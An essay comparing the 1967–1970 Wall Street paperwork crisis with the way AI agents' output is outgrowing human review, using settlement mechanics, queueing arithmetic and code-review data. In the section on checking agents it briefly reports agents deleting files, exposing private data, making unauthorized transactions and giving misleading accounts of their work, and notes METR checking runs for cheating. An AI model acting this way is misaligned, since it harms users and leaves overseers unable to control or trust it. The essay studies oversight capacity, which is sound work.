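# When oversight capacity falls behind the volume of automated activity: the 1967–1970 paperwork crisis and the review of AI agents

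## Background: share settlement in the 1960s and the review of AI agents

The paperwork crisis was a breakdown in the processing of share trades in the United States between 1967 and 1970. Investors were trading more shares than ever before, and brokerage firms took their orders without much trouble but could not keep up with the work each order created: recording the trade, getting a paper certificate from the seller's side to the buyer's, and collecting the money. This work was done by the back office, which Schussel (1969), who was supervising automation projects for Wall Street firms at the time, described as the production side of the business. The front office earned the firm's income by selling securities, and the back office had to process whatever was sold.

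People who supervise AI agents have begun to face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step instruction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The paperwork crisis is an older case in which work accumulated faster than people could check it. Its outcome is known, and Congress and the regulators documented the crisis in unusual detail.

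### One share trade, from order to certificate

A share trade begins with a contract in which two brokers agree on a price. Settlement comes some days later, when they exchange the securities for the money. According to *The Historical Context of Stock Settlement and Blockchain*, the trouble of 1968 was entirely in settlement, since brokers could easily keep up with their customers' orders.

In its 1971 *Self-Regulation-Financial Examinations and Inspections*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, traced the route of a trade through a broker's offices. Brokers then had five business days to settle a trade. In 1967 they had four, so a trade made on a Monday was due to settle that Friday.

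Suppose that on such a Monday a customer orders 100 shares of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The firm's trader on the exchange floor agrees on a price with another broker and sends back a report listing the security, the quantity, the price and the other broker. A clerk in the Purchase and Sales Department matches the report to the customer's order and works out the bill, including commission and taxes. The Margin Department, which keeps the customers' accounts, enters the purchase.

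Next the two brokers have to confirm that they agree on what they traded. Each sends a list of its trades to a clearing corporation, which the exchange runs for this purpose, and on Tuesday each gets back a list showing which trades match and which do not. When a trade does not match, the clerks check their own papers, then telephone the other firm, and if that fails, ask the floor traders to check their notes. A trade can go forward only if both sides agree on it. According to the SEC's *Management and Operational Deficiencies*, the Rand Corporation, a research institute that the exchanges had hired, put the share of trades that failed this comparison at 6 percent. Each of these trades was rework, meaning an item that returns to the queue because someone handled it wrongly the first time.

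For the matched trades, the clearing corporation offset each broker's purchases of a given share against its sales, so the broker had to deliver or receive only the difference. This process, called netting, eliminated many deliveries. It also meant that a broker often received shares from a firm it had not traded with that day.

Meanwhile the firm's clerks entered the purchase in two sets of books. One was kept in dollars. The other, the stock record, was kept in shares, because share prices move after a trade and a dollar figure would soon be wrong. Clerks recorded each holding twice in the stock record, with a "long" entry for the owner and a "short" entry for the certificate's location or the party who still had to deliver it. The two sides had to be equal. For the customer's 100 shares, the long entry was the customer and the short entry, until Friday, was the delivering broker.

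By Thursday the delivery instructions had reached the cage, the guarded room where a firm kept its certificates. On Friday morning a clerk in the selling firm's cage took out certificates that the firm was free to use and gave them to a messenger. Clerks at the buying firm checked the name of the security, the number of shares and the form of the certificate. If they did not recognize the delivery, they sent it back marked "DK", for "don't know". The money moved through the clearing corporation in the afternoon. Time's *Wall Street Speeding It Up* (1968) noted that no machine could process a certificate, so clerks counted, sorted, alphabetized and routed them by hand.

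The customer had now paid, but the certificate still carried somebody else's name. Many customers left their shares in "street name", registered to the broker. If a customer wanted their own name on the certificate, a transfer clerk checked the endorsements and taxes and sent it to the company's transfer agent, usually a bank, which updated the list of shareholders and issued a new certificate. Transfer agents also split certificates, since a broker could not use a certificate for 500 shares to deliver 100. According to Rand, a transfer took eight days, so a broker who needed a certificate split before delivery would miss the settlement date unless the firm could borrow shares.

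This describes a single trade, but the SEC pointed out that each department was handling many trades from several days at once.

### Fails to deliver

If the certificates were not in the cage on settlement day, the seller's broker could not deliver them on time, and its clerk recorded the trade in a ledger of "fails to deliver". The buyer's broker recorded the same trade as a "fail to receive". The seller's broker still owed the shares under the contract. A fail that lasted more than 30 days was called an "aged fail".

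A fail could start in many ordinary ways, such as the selling customer handing over the certificate late, the transfer agent still holding it, or a clerk putting it in the wrong box. Fails were dangerous because they spread. Suppose broker A sells 100 shares to broker B, and B has sold the same 100 shares to broker C. If A does not deliver, B has nothing to give C, and one missing certificate has produced two fails. If C had also sold the shares to D, there would be three, even though B and C may have made no mistake.

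They still carried a risk, because C could lose patience and order a buy-in, which means buying the shares in the market at B's expense. If the price had risen since the trade, B had to pay the difference. The SEC described brokers who were exposed in this way by someone else's failure to deliver. The mechanism is not limited to paper settlement, since Federal Reserve (2017) research on present-day securities dealers describes it too and calls it a "daisy chain".

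Because of this chain, a firm could not protect itself just by running its own operations well. The New York Stock Exchange made this complaint on its members' behalf in *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971). The chain also meant that the total value of fails, which everyone on Wall Street watched, overstated the value of the missing certificates, because it counted the same missing certificate once for each broker waiting to pass it on.

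Time reported that customers waited weeks for certificates, account statements and dividend checks that had once taken days. Dividends were especially troublesome because a company paid them to whoever was on its list of shareholders on a set date. If shares were re-registered late, the money went to the previous holder and the buyer's broker had to claim it back. William Jaenike, who then worked at the American Stock Exchange, later called this "a monumental accounting problem" in DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, a history of the company that now settles most US share trades.

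### The crisis in outline

Trading on the NYSE grew from about five million shares a day in 1965 to twelve million in 1968, according to Wells's *Certificates and Computers* (2000). The steepest part of the rise began in early 1967, and in August the exchange shortened nine trading days by 90 minutes each so that back offices could catch up. In 1968 the backlog of unprocessed items became unmanageable. The markets closed one day a week from June 12, but fails to deliver at NYSE member firms still reached $4.13 billion at the end of the year, by the exchange's count. At the end of 1966 they had been about $850 million, according to the SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971). Firms brought the paperwork under control during 1969. Share prices and trading volume fell that year and into 1970, and firms that had spent heavily on clerks and computers no longer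 earned enough in commissions to pay for them. In 1969 and 1970, 129 NYSE member firms closed, merged or passed to new owners. Nationwide, nearly a sixth of all brokerage firms had been lost by the end of 1970, according to Wells. Congress created a federal scheme to protect brokers' customers that December. A central depository, which had begun moving shares by bookkeeping entry in June 1968, gradually replaced much of the physical delivery of certificates.

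### The exchange and the commission above it

The NYSE both ran a market and supervised the firms that traded on it. US law calls an industry body with legal duties to supervise its members a self-regulatory organization. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required the exchange to discipline members who broke the act. The exchange also set rules on how much capital a firm must hold, sent examiners, and could fine a firm or restrict its business. The American Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had the same standing. NASD members also traded "over the counter", meaning directly with one another rather than on an exchange. The NYSE mattered most because it handled almost three-quarters of the dollar volume on all the exchanges.

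The SEC oversaw these bodies and mostly left the supervising to them. It inspected the exchanges, commented on their rules, and acted directly against a brokerage firm when it thought the industry's own action would fall short. Its powers over the exchanges were limited. The SEC told Congress in 1971 that it could neither stop an exchange from adopting a rule nor strike the rule out afterwards. It could require changes on certain listed subjects, but only through a slow procedure. It could not enforce an exchange's rules against a member firm itself. It could cancel an exchange's registration, but it considered that penalty too extreme to use.

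Nobody had authority over the full route of a certificate. The SEC had no direct authority over the transfer work of transfer agents, and the NYSE had no direct jurisdiction over trades made over the counter, which accounted for most of the fails. Regulators were also used to looking for other problems. Robert Haack, the exchange's president, told a congressional subcommittee in 1969 that they had traditionally looked for fraud, manipulation and weak finances, and that record-keeping had never been a serious problem for the industry before 1967.

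### Where a person can check an AI agent

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot gives one answer to one request, which the user can read. The agent makes a plan, picks a software tool, and uses what the tool returns to continue the task. An agent that a company sets to fix a fault in its billing software might search the code, edit six files, run tests and write to the customers who received wrong bills. The freedom to choose and take these steps also creates the dangers. Mitchell and colleagues list cases in which agents deleted files without notice, made private data public, or carried out financial transactions that no one had authorized.

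Here, "review" means a check of an action or output by someone or something that can stop or correct it. A person can make that check at three points.

The earliest point of review is approval before an action. The agent stops before, for instance, writing to customers, and passes the decision to a human, which is called escalation. This is the only point at which the reviewer can prevent irreversible harm. But the reviewer sees only one step in a long series, and to judge it must know what the agent has done so far and what it plans to do next. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who answer so many of these requests that they stop attending to what they approve.

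Review of finished work takes place after the agent finishes and before anyone relies on the result. An engineer reads the whole change to the billing software and decides whether to put it into use. The reviewer has the complete product, but any messages the agent sent along the way have already gone out. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that this review is enough by itself, because AI systems make kinds of errors that people reading the output tend to miss, and agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

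The last check is a close audit of a sample of the work already in use. If agents made 1,000 software changes in a month, 10 of them contained a serious fault, and an auditor picked 50 at random, the chance that the 50 would include at least one faulty change is about 40 percent. Any particular faulty change would have a 95 percent chance of escaping. An audit of this size is poor at catching faults. It is more useful for estimating, when repeated over several months, roughly how many errors a company's other checks let through. Brokerage firms had a similar check in the annual audit, when accountants counted every certificate in the firm's possession. The SEC found that firms had typically learned only then that securities were missing.

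### The comparison

In both cases, work arrives faster than review capacity allows, meaning the number of items people can properly check in a given time. In 1967, salespeople brought in trades regardless of how many the clerks could compare, record and deliver. A company that gives its staff AI agents can similarly increase the number of documents, code changes and pending actions without adding people competent to judge them. In either case, a backlog forms or the checking gets worse.

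Share settlement differs from much of the work AI agents do because it has a definite right answer. Either 100 shares of the right company arrived or they did not, and two brokers who recorded the same trade separately could compare their records. Clerks needed care and training, but they were checking facts. AI agents often produce long texts or programs for which, as Mitchell and colleagues say, no single correct answer exists. Some of their work allows a firmer test, since a program either passes its automated tests or doesn't, but the experienced developers whom Mitchell and colleagues discuss were too quick to assume that code which passed was correct. For much of the rest, the reviewer has to judge whether the work is good enough and whether something important is missing.

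A count of completed items is a better measure of work done in settlement than in review. A brokerage firm that settled 5,000 trades in a day had done 5,000 pieces of work, but a team that approved 5,000 agent outputs may have read them all or may have given only nominal review, which is approval without enough scrutiny to catch a serious error. Mistakes in settlement were also easier to find later, because a clerk who accepted the wrong certificate left a mismatch in the stock record that a later count could expose, while a reviewer who approves a plausible but mistaken report usually leaves no such evidence.

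## How a backlog forms and makes itself worse

An office can have a backlog even if it can process more work than it receives on an average day. Trades arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a busy morning leaves a pile that the clerks clear in quieter periods. Those periods are rare if the office has little spare capacity. A few formulas from queueing theory show how quickly the pile grows as spare capacity runs out, and how errors affect an office already near capacity. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real firm.

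### The arithmetic of a queue

Let λ, the arrival rate, be the average number of new items that reach an office in a day. Let μ, the processing rate, be the average number its clerks could finish in a day if they always had work in front of them. Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, connects the backlog to the delay:

backlog = λ × average time an item spends in the office

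If 95 items arrive each day and each spends a fifth of a day in the office, the office holds 19 items on average. This relationship, Little's law, applies to almost any queue whose averages are stable. Given the arrival rate, it can be used to calculate the backlog from the delay or the delay from the backlog, but predicting either one requires a model of how work arrives and how long each item takes to process.

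In the simplest model, if items arrive at rate λ and clerks can process them at rate μ, an item spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) in the office, including the time a clerk spends on it. Suppose the clerks can process 100 items a day. When 80 arrive each day, the average time is 0.05 day. When 95 arrive it is 0.2 day, and when 99 arrive it is a full day. From 80 to 99 arrivals, the work increases by less than a quarter, but the delay becomes twenty times as long. By Little's law, the average backlog grows from 4 items to 99.

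The model assumes that items arrive at random and independently of one another, and that processing times vary at random around a constant average, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that one clerk or team takes the items in order of arrival and finishes all of them, and that λ stays below μ long enough for the averages to settle. A brokerage back office met few of these conditions. For instance, news sends many investors to their brokers at once, and such bursts make queues longer than the formula predicts, while very regular processing times make them shorter. But the delay still climbs steeply as λ approaches μ.

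Once the arrival rate λ exceeds the processing rate μ, the averages never settle, and the backlog grows by the difference every day. If 110 items a day arrive for 20 working days, the same office, which can process 100 a day, ends up 200 items behind. If arrivals then drop to 95 a day, the clerks reduce the backlog by only five items a day and need 40 working days to clear it.

### What errors add to the load

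Now suppose that clerks mishandle a share p of the items, and that these come back as rework. Clerks mishandle the same share of the rework, which comes back again, and so on. The total load over all rounds is λ/(1 − p).

Suppose an office can process 100 items a day and receives 85. If 10 percent of the items it handles come back because of errors, its load is 94 items a day. The office keeps up, but an item takes about 0.2 day to finish, three times as long as it would without errors. If 20 percent come back, the load rises to 106, more than the office can process. Of the 100 items it handles each day, 80 leave for good and 20 return, while 85 new ones arrive. The backlog grows by five items a day without limit, even though customers are placing no more orders than before. For this office, the threshold is an error rate of 15 percent.

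The formula assumes that a returned item is no harder than a new one and no more likely to go wrong. It also assumes that μ is fixed, but tired people slow down, and tired reviewers of AI output may instead check less carefully. The same formula applies when a team sends faulty work back to an AI agent, because every corrected version needs another review.

The Rand Corporation's study of settlement, which the SEC summarized, gives some rework rates from the period. Large customers such as pension funds often had their brokers deliver securities to a bank, which paid on delivery. Rand estimated that banks refused 30 percent of these deliveries for lack of instructions. If each new attempt was as likely to fail as the first, 100 such deliveries took about 143 attempts. Often the customer was at fault, having forgotten to tell its bank about the purchase or failed to deposit the money. Another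 5 percent of deliveries failed because the certificates were in the wrong denomination. Rand estimated that fails cost brokers $125 million a year. It expected lower rejection rates, combined with faster transfers, partial deliveries and a better order of delivery, to reduce this to $36 million, so fewer rejections alone would have saved less.

### A ten-year forecast overtaken in two

In December 1965 the New York Stock Exchange forecast that trading would reach 9 to 11 million shares a day by 1975. Trading was already in that range in 1967, when the year's total of 2.53 billion shares averaged about ten million a day. The SEC found that days of 15 million shares were not uncommon by then.

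The next year was worse. According to Time's *Wall Street*, volume after April 1, 1968 averaged 14 million shares a day, 40 percent more than in the first quarter, and reached 21.35 million on one Thursday in June. Share volume is only a rough measure of clerical work, since a trade of 10,000 shares needs about as many entries as a trade of 100. But Paul Tobin, a partner at the brokerage firm Paine, Webber, Jackson & Curtis, told the magazine that there were not enough people, space or equipment to cope.

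Firms had brought some of this on themselves. Members of the New York Stock Exchange increased their offices from 3,521 in 1965 to 4,278 in 1968, and the SEC complained that they had put their resources into selling and neglected processing the trades. The exchange told Congress that brokerage firms also had to process business as it came in, because they could not stockpile the service they sold.

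### Errors that outlived the trades

Everyone was already working overtime, so many firms first responded by keeping up with the current day's trades and putting off research into errors until volume went down. The SEC found that this made the errors compound. By the time firms had people to spare, so much time had passed and so much had happened to the certificates that many errors were virtually impossible to resolve. Firms that tried to keep up with their errors fared little better. By the time they had researched one day's errors, they had a larger number of new ones, which the SEC described as "a worse treadmill".

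These errors showed up as stock record differences, where a firm could not match the owners of shares with the shares' locations. In a short difference, the books showed that the firm owed someone securities that it did not have and could not locate. In a long difference, the firm had certificates but did not know who owned them. Some differences were only bookkeeping errors, such as when a clerk entered 100 common shares for the owner and 100 preferred shares for the location. Others meant that certificates had gone to the wrong place.

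A firm could not tell from its books alone which kind of difference it had. If the cause was a bookkeeping mistake that it could not find, it might have to buy the shares anyway, because it could not prove that they had never been missing. If a clerk had sent a customer's certificates to the wrong firm two years earlier, the brokerage had little hope of getting them back and had to buy replacements out of its income.

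At Hayden, Stone, a large retail firm, annual audits found short differences of $0.9 million in 1966, $4.0 million in 1967 and $10.3 million in 1968. The auditors reported that clerks were making entries in the stock record that nobody reviewed and entering corrections without enough research, so some of the corrections were new errors. The total fell to $6.9 million by April 1970, but the SEC attributed this more to falling share prices than to clerks solving the problems.

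The SEC compared each firm's short differences at its 1969 audit with its net worth:

| Firm | Net worth ($ million) | Short differences ($ million) | Differences as a share of net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | 291.8 | 9.4 | 3% |
| Bache | 61.0 | 2.8 | 5% |
| Paine, Webber | 24.4 | 2.0 | 8% |
| duPont | 22.9 | 8.8 | 38% |
| Goodbody | 26.4 | 18.0 | 68% |
| Hayden, Stone | 10.8 | 8.9 | 82% |
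| Blair | 1.4 | 2.9 | 202% |
| Dempsey-Tegeler | 5.7 | 12.1 | 213% |

The percentages reflect a firm's wealth as well as its accuracy. Merrill Lynch had a larger total of short differences than Hayden, Stone, but it was a far bigger firm and could have paid for all of them. Blair and Dempsey-Tegeler could not have paid for theirs, and both failed.

Dempsey-Tegeler kept its records in five cities. In September 1968 SEC staff looked at about 1,000 customer accounts in the firm's St. Louis office and found recording errors in roughly 30 percent. At its Los Angeles accounting center, auditors compared the books with a count of the certificates as of the end of August and found 1,661 differences. They had reduced the number to 630 by the time they left in the middle of October. Over the next sixteen weeks the firm's own employees resolved only 45 more. The age of the errors explains only part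 of this slowdown, because the auditors were no longer helping and the easy cases had presumably been resolved first. Despite all this work, the number of differences across the whole firm rose from 5,241 in August 1968 to 5,900 the following June.

A firm short of cash could be tempted to sell its long differences, the certificates that nobody had claimed. Hayden, Stone researched its long differences briefly and then sold them. By the time it counted its securities in April 1970, owners had come forward for $979,605 worth of what it had sold, which turned those long differences into shortages. Francis I. duPont & Company also sold off long differences, and its officials told the exchange they had so many problems that they had put stock record differences at the bottom of the list. According to *Francis I. duPont & Company* (1971), an appendix to the House Special Subcommittee on Investigations'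 *Review of SEC Records of the Demise of Selected Broker-Dealers* (1971), the firm had had serious operating problems since 1968 and still hadn't solved them at the end of January 1971, although trading had been slower for much of that time.

### How delays reached sound firms

Because fails spread from one broker to the next, part of a sound firm's λ came from other firms' mistakes. Its clerks had to record each late delivery as a fail, chase the other broker, and deal with their own customer's complaints, and none of this work earned a commission.

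Helping another broker was hardest when it had lost track of what it owed. Auditors found that Dempsey-Tegeler, McDonnell & Co. and Hayden, Stone all had fails with brokers whose names they did not know. In 1969 these made up 28 percent of the value of Dempsey-Tegeler's fails to deliver. When its employees began going through the cards that recorded fails, they found that the firm had already delivered many of the securities. Part of the recorded backlog therefore did not exist, but the employees had to research each card to find out which part.

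Delays also built up at the transfer agents, which re-registered certificates to new owners. The SEC described their offices as overtaxed, but it also reported that masses of finished certificates sat at their windows because brokers lacked the staff to collect them. The agents blamed the brokers for the slow transfers. Both accounts are plausible, since delays at the brokers could slow the agents as well as the reverse. More clerks at the transfer agents would not have helped much while brokers could not collect the finished certificates.

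Late registration also meant that brokers had to reclaim misdirected dividends. A study for the American Stock Exchange in September 1969 estimated that more than $100 million in dividends was held in accounts awaiting a decision about who owned it, and that a large retail firm might employ as many as fifty people to handle dividends. The companies' paying agents did not say which certificates a payment was for, so a broker whose stock record contained errors might be unable to work out which customer should get the money. An old mistake could therefore hold up every later dividend on the same shares.

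### Hiring in a hurry

Firms tried to hire more clerks, first from one another. As the SEC pointed out, this did nothing for the industry as a whole. A clerk who changed firms reduced one backlog but added to another, and had to learn the new firm's procedures. Firms then hired people with no training.

Wilmer Wright, whose consulting firm had studied brokerage operations for years, explained in a 1971 speech why hiring more staff backfired. Most firms sat a new employee beside an experienced clerk to learn the job. The clerk was not a trained instructor and often did not fully understand the job. While teaching, the clerk got about half as much done. Wright estimated that each new employee temporarily reduced a firm's capacity by half an employee. Exchange members added 25,000 people in a single year, an increase of 20 percent.

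The office in the earlier example has 100 clerks who together can process 100 items a day, and 95 items arrive. By those figures, if it hires 20 people at once, its capacity falls to 90 until they are trained, and a backlog forms. Once they are trained, capacity should rise to 120. The example exaggerates the industry's loss at any given moment, because the 25,000 did not all start on the same day and many were not clerks. But hiring in the middle of a crisis clearly reduced capacity before adding any.

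The new clerks also made more mistakes. Wright reported that errors involving money were five times as frequent in 1968 as in 1964, and other errors at least three times, and blamed the lack of trained employees. In the same speech, Wright estimated that correcting one error produced at least three new ones. Taken literally, this means one error would lead to three, then nine, then 27, and the office could never recover, however many clerks it employed. Since several firms did clear up their records, the ratio cannot have held everywhere or for long. It may include small slips that somebody caught at once. But even with close to one new error per correction, the office would have spent most of its time on rework.

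The industry's accounts also show losses growing faster than income. Exchange members' losses from errors and bad debts rose more than tenfold, from $8.8 million in 1964 to $93.0 million in 1968, while their commission income roughly tripled. In 1969 commission income was back to about its 1967 level, but losses were $107.7 million, compared with $44.6 million in 1967. These totals include bad debts, but the SEC thought most of those also resulted from operational problems. It is less certain when the errors occurred, because part of the 1969 figure came from errors made in earlier years that firms had finally given up trying to resolve.

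### Computers installed without a fallback

Other firms turned to computers. Schussel was surprised at how complicated the work was to automate, and Wells concludes that computers required more sophisticated management than most firms could provide. A firm that changes its bookkeeping system can protect itself by updating the old records alongside the new ones until the two agree. That means doing the work twice for a while, which a firm with a backlog has little capacity to do, and many firms skipped it.

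Amott, Baker & Co. moved from manual to computerized bookkeeping in November 1968 and did not keep up its manual records. The exchange told the SEC that by the end of December the firm "had lost complete control of its records". In May 1968, McDonnell & Co. removed half of its existing data-processing capacity to make room for a new IBM computer. The conversion ran late, and when auditors examined the firm's position as of October 31, the new machine was still not handling any current work. The old equipment was breaking down, the data-processing department had its own backlog, and the clerks who monitored customers' credit were getting their information too late to act on it. Meanwhile, the firm's customer accounts had grown from 17,500 in 1964 to 47,500.

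A report sponsored in 1970 by the accounting firm Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery described a firm that let its senior clerks go when they asked for a raise, because it expected a computer to replace them. The conversion dragged on, and the firm was left with fewer qualified clerks and no working computer.

Lehman Brothers had the most spectacular failure, but it recovered. It automated its bookkeeping in April 1968, and at the end of May its stock record showed long differences of $473 million and short differences of $220 million. By the end of July the firm had reduced them to $61 million and $54 million. The remaining differences were harder to resolve, and in August it brought in between 80 and 100 experienced people from its auditors to work solely on these. By November 30 each total was below $4 million. The speed of the early progress suggests that much of the original figure came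 from bookkeeping confusion and that most of the securities were not actually missing. Few firms could have paid for as much help as the remaining differences required.

### Disorder and theft

Before 1967 the industry lost little to theft. Thieves who broke into registered mail in the early 1960s looking for jewelry routinely destroyed the stock certificates they found, because they could not sell them. But for 1967 to 1970, banks and brokers reported $102 million in lost or stolen securities to the New York City police, who recovered $39 million. Records in a national crime database suggested a total of more than $400 million by the end of 1970. The SEC did not try to choose between the figures, and the true amount is hard to establish because lost and stolen certificates look the same in a firm's books.

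The same confusion made stealing easier, because a firm that did not know what it was supposed to have could not tell what was missing. According to the police, employees did most of the stealing and organized crime disposed of the certificates, often by pledging them as security for loans from banks, which did not examine them closely. Eventually thieves were stealing particular shares in particular denominations to order. Hurried hiring added to the danger, because firms could not get the police to check new employees' fingerprints until New York passed a law in 1969.

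Many firms kept quiet about the losses they did discover. Some feared for their reputation, and others did not want their insurer or the exchange to find out how bad their operations were. Their silence made it less likely that anyone would catch the thief or stop the stolen certificates from changing hands. Each theft also added a short difference for the clerks to investigate, on top of those with innocent causes.

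### Firms that kept up

Some firms went through these years without serious trouble. The New York Stock Exchange said that many members had seen the need for better back offices in the late 1950s and early 1960s and had installed automated equipment then. By 1967 they had years of experience with it, gained while they still had capacity to spare. When volume rose, firms that coped simplified their procedures and tightened their personnel policies. Many opened their offices six or seven days a week, some added a second daily shift, and others worked around the clock when they had to. A second shift eases shortages of desks and machines as well as people, but it still needs clerks who know the work.

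The exchange was describing its own members to a congressional committee and had reason to stress their successes. Its officials had also learned to be careful with firms that said they were coping. In October 1970 Fred Stock, who worked in the department that supervised members, told a meeting of brokerage accountants about firms that had admitted to a few problems but insisted their operations were basically under control. The exchange left some of them alone at first, then had to restrict their business late in 1969. Stock said those same firms had suffered the worst squeeze on profits in the six months before the meeting.

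## How AI agent output is outgrowing human review

Trading on the New York Stock Exchange grew about two and a half times between 1965 and 1968, and many back offices could not keep up. In software, the output of AI agents is growing faster than that. Most of the evidence about review comes from software, because programmers' tools record every proposed change, who reviewed it and how long the review took. Evidence from science and patent offices is thinner, but it also suggests that review is falling behind.

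### What agents can now produce

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can manage. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR uses the results to estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

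In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. That is more than three days' work for a person, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the work may reach a reviewer the same day. One user can also run several agents at once.

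An agent also fails half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, and someone has to identify the failures. A program can score most results in METR's tests, but several people still check the runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs for a new model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of these checks and equipment breakdowns.

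The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

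These hours also may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and need little background knowledge, and agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. For tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, agents can finish much less on their own than the chart indicates. That would not reduce reviewers' work, because an agent that fails usually still produces output that a person has to judge.

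Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its code output in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company did not define a contribution, and it had reason to quote a large number because it was about to sell shares.

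The pace of AI progress has increased far less than the volume of code. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot retrace the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

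Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has suggested one reason for such a gap. Kwa points out that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only up to a limit. Some colleagues disagree with Kwa's wider model, but this limit follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to build and checking it. If each line still needed as much deciding and checking, they could at most double their output, even if writing took no time. To produce 45 times as much, they would have to spend less than a twentieth as long deciding about and checking each line. AI systems may now do some of that work, and some of the new code may not need it, but engineers working similar hours cannot be giving each line as much attention as they did in 2024.

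Anthropic is an extreme case, but agent use is spreading quickly elsewhere. In a report on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that the proportion of projects showing agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Software reviewers under load

A programmer who wants to change shared software usually submits a "pull request", a proposed change that somebody else reviews before merging it into the main code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that this used to work because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. An agent can write a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph.

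Faros AI, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani reports that developers merged considerably more pull requests and that agents' pull requests were 51 percent larger on average. The median review took more than five times as long, and the wait for a first review roughly doubled. Pull requests merged without review rose by 31 percent, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Teams with mature, disciplined practices did no better than others.

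These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the same period, such as new staff or tighter deadlines, could account for part of the difference. A review could also take five times as long either because the reviewer reads more carefully or because the pull request sits untouched for days. The longer wait for a first look suggests that at least some of the increase is waiting. The rise in unreviewed merges is hard to interpret without the earlier rate. If the 31 percent refers to their number, and total merges grew by more than that, the unreviewed share fell. The figures are better evidence that reviewers fell behind than that they stopped reviewing.

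GitClear, which sells tools for analyzing code, found that people who use AI every day produce about four times as much code as people who do not use it. Their productivity rose only about 12 percent compared with their own output a year earlier. Osmani combines these figures into four times the code for a tenth more value and attributes the difference to review, but the first figure compares different people and the second compares the same people over time. Stronger developers were more likely to use AI daily, so the daily users probably wrote more code than others before they had AI. GitClear's Bill Harding says that even some of the 12 percent reflects this. The extra code does burden reviewers, who have to read it all, but AI must have increased output less than fourfold if its daily users were already writing more.

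Companies that sell automated review have also published figures. CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the 320 that AI had helped to write as in the 150 written by people alone. GitHub counted more than 60 million reviews by its Copilot product, a tenfold increase in under a year, and said that more than one in five reviews on its site now involves an agent. GitHub's figures show how quickly programmers are handing checks to machines, but not how many of those reviews found a fault or whether anyone acted on them.

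### Rising submissions in science and patents

Journals, conferences and patent offices have to judge whatever outsiders send them, and AI makes it easier to send more. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. Scientists who started using language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month is weak evidence of a trend.

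Naito also reports that about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. Invented references are unusually easy to catch, because a reviewer only has to look them up. Reviewers evidently didn't check these, though they may not have looked up references before AI either. At another conference, ICLR 2026, an estimated 21 percent of the reviews were themselves entirely AI-generated.

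### How review becomes nominal

Naito puts the limit on review in one line. If V items arrive in a given period, each needs L hours of a reviewer's time, and the reviewers have C hours available, they can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

Suppose ten reviewers each have four hours a day for review and a proper review takes half an hour. Together they can handle 80 items a day. If 160 arrive, they can leave half unread or spend 15 minutes on each. When brokerage clerks ran out of time, unprocessed trades piled up, but reviewers who run out of time can clear their backlog by approving everything in it.

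Hiring more reviewers buys less time than it seems to. If the review load V × L grows at a rate g each year, Naito calculates, doubling the capacity C postpones the moment when the load exceeds it by

ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years

At 30 percent growth, this comes to 2.6 years. It would be 3.6 months if review work grew as fast as METR's time horizons, but nobody has shown that review work grows that fast. The model describes institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much the public sends them, whereas a company can decide how many agents to run.

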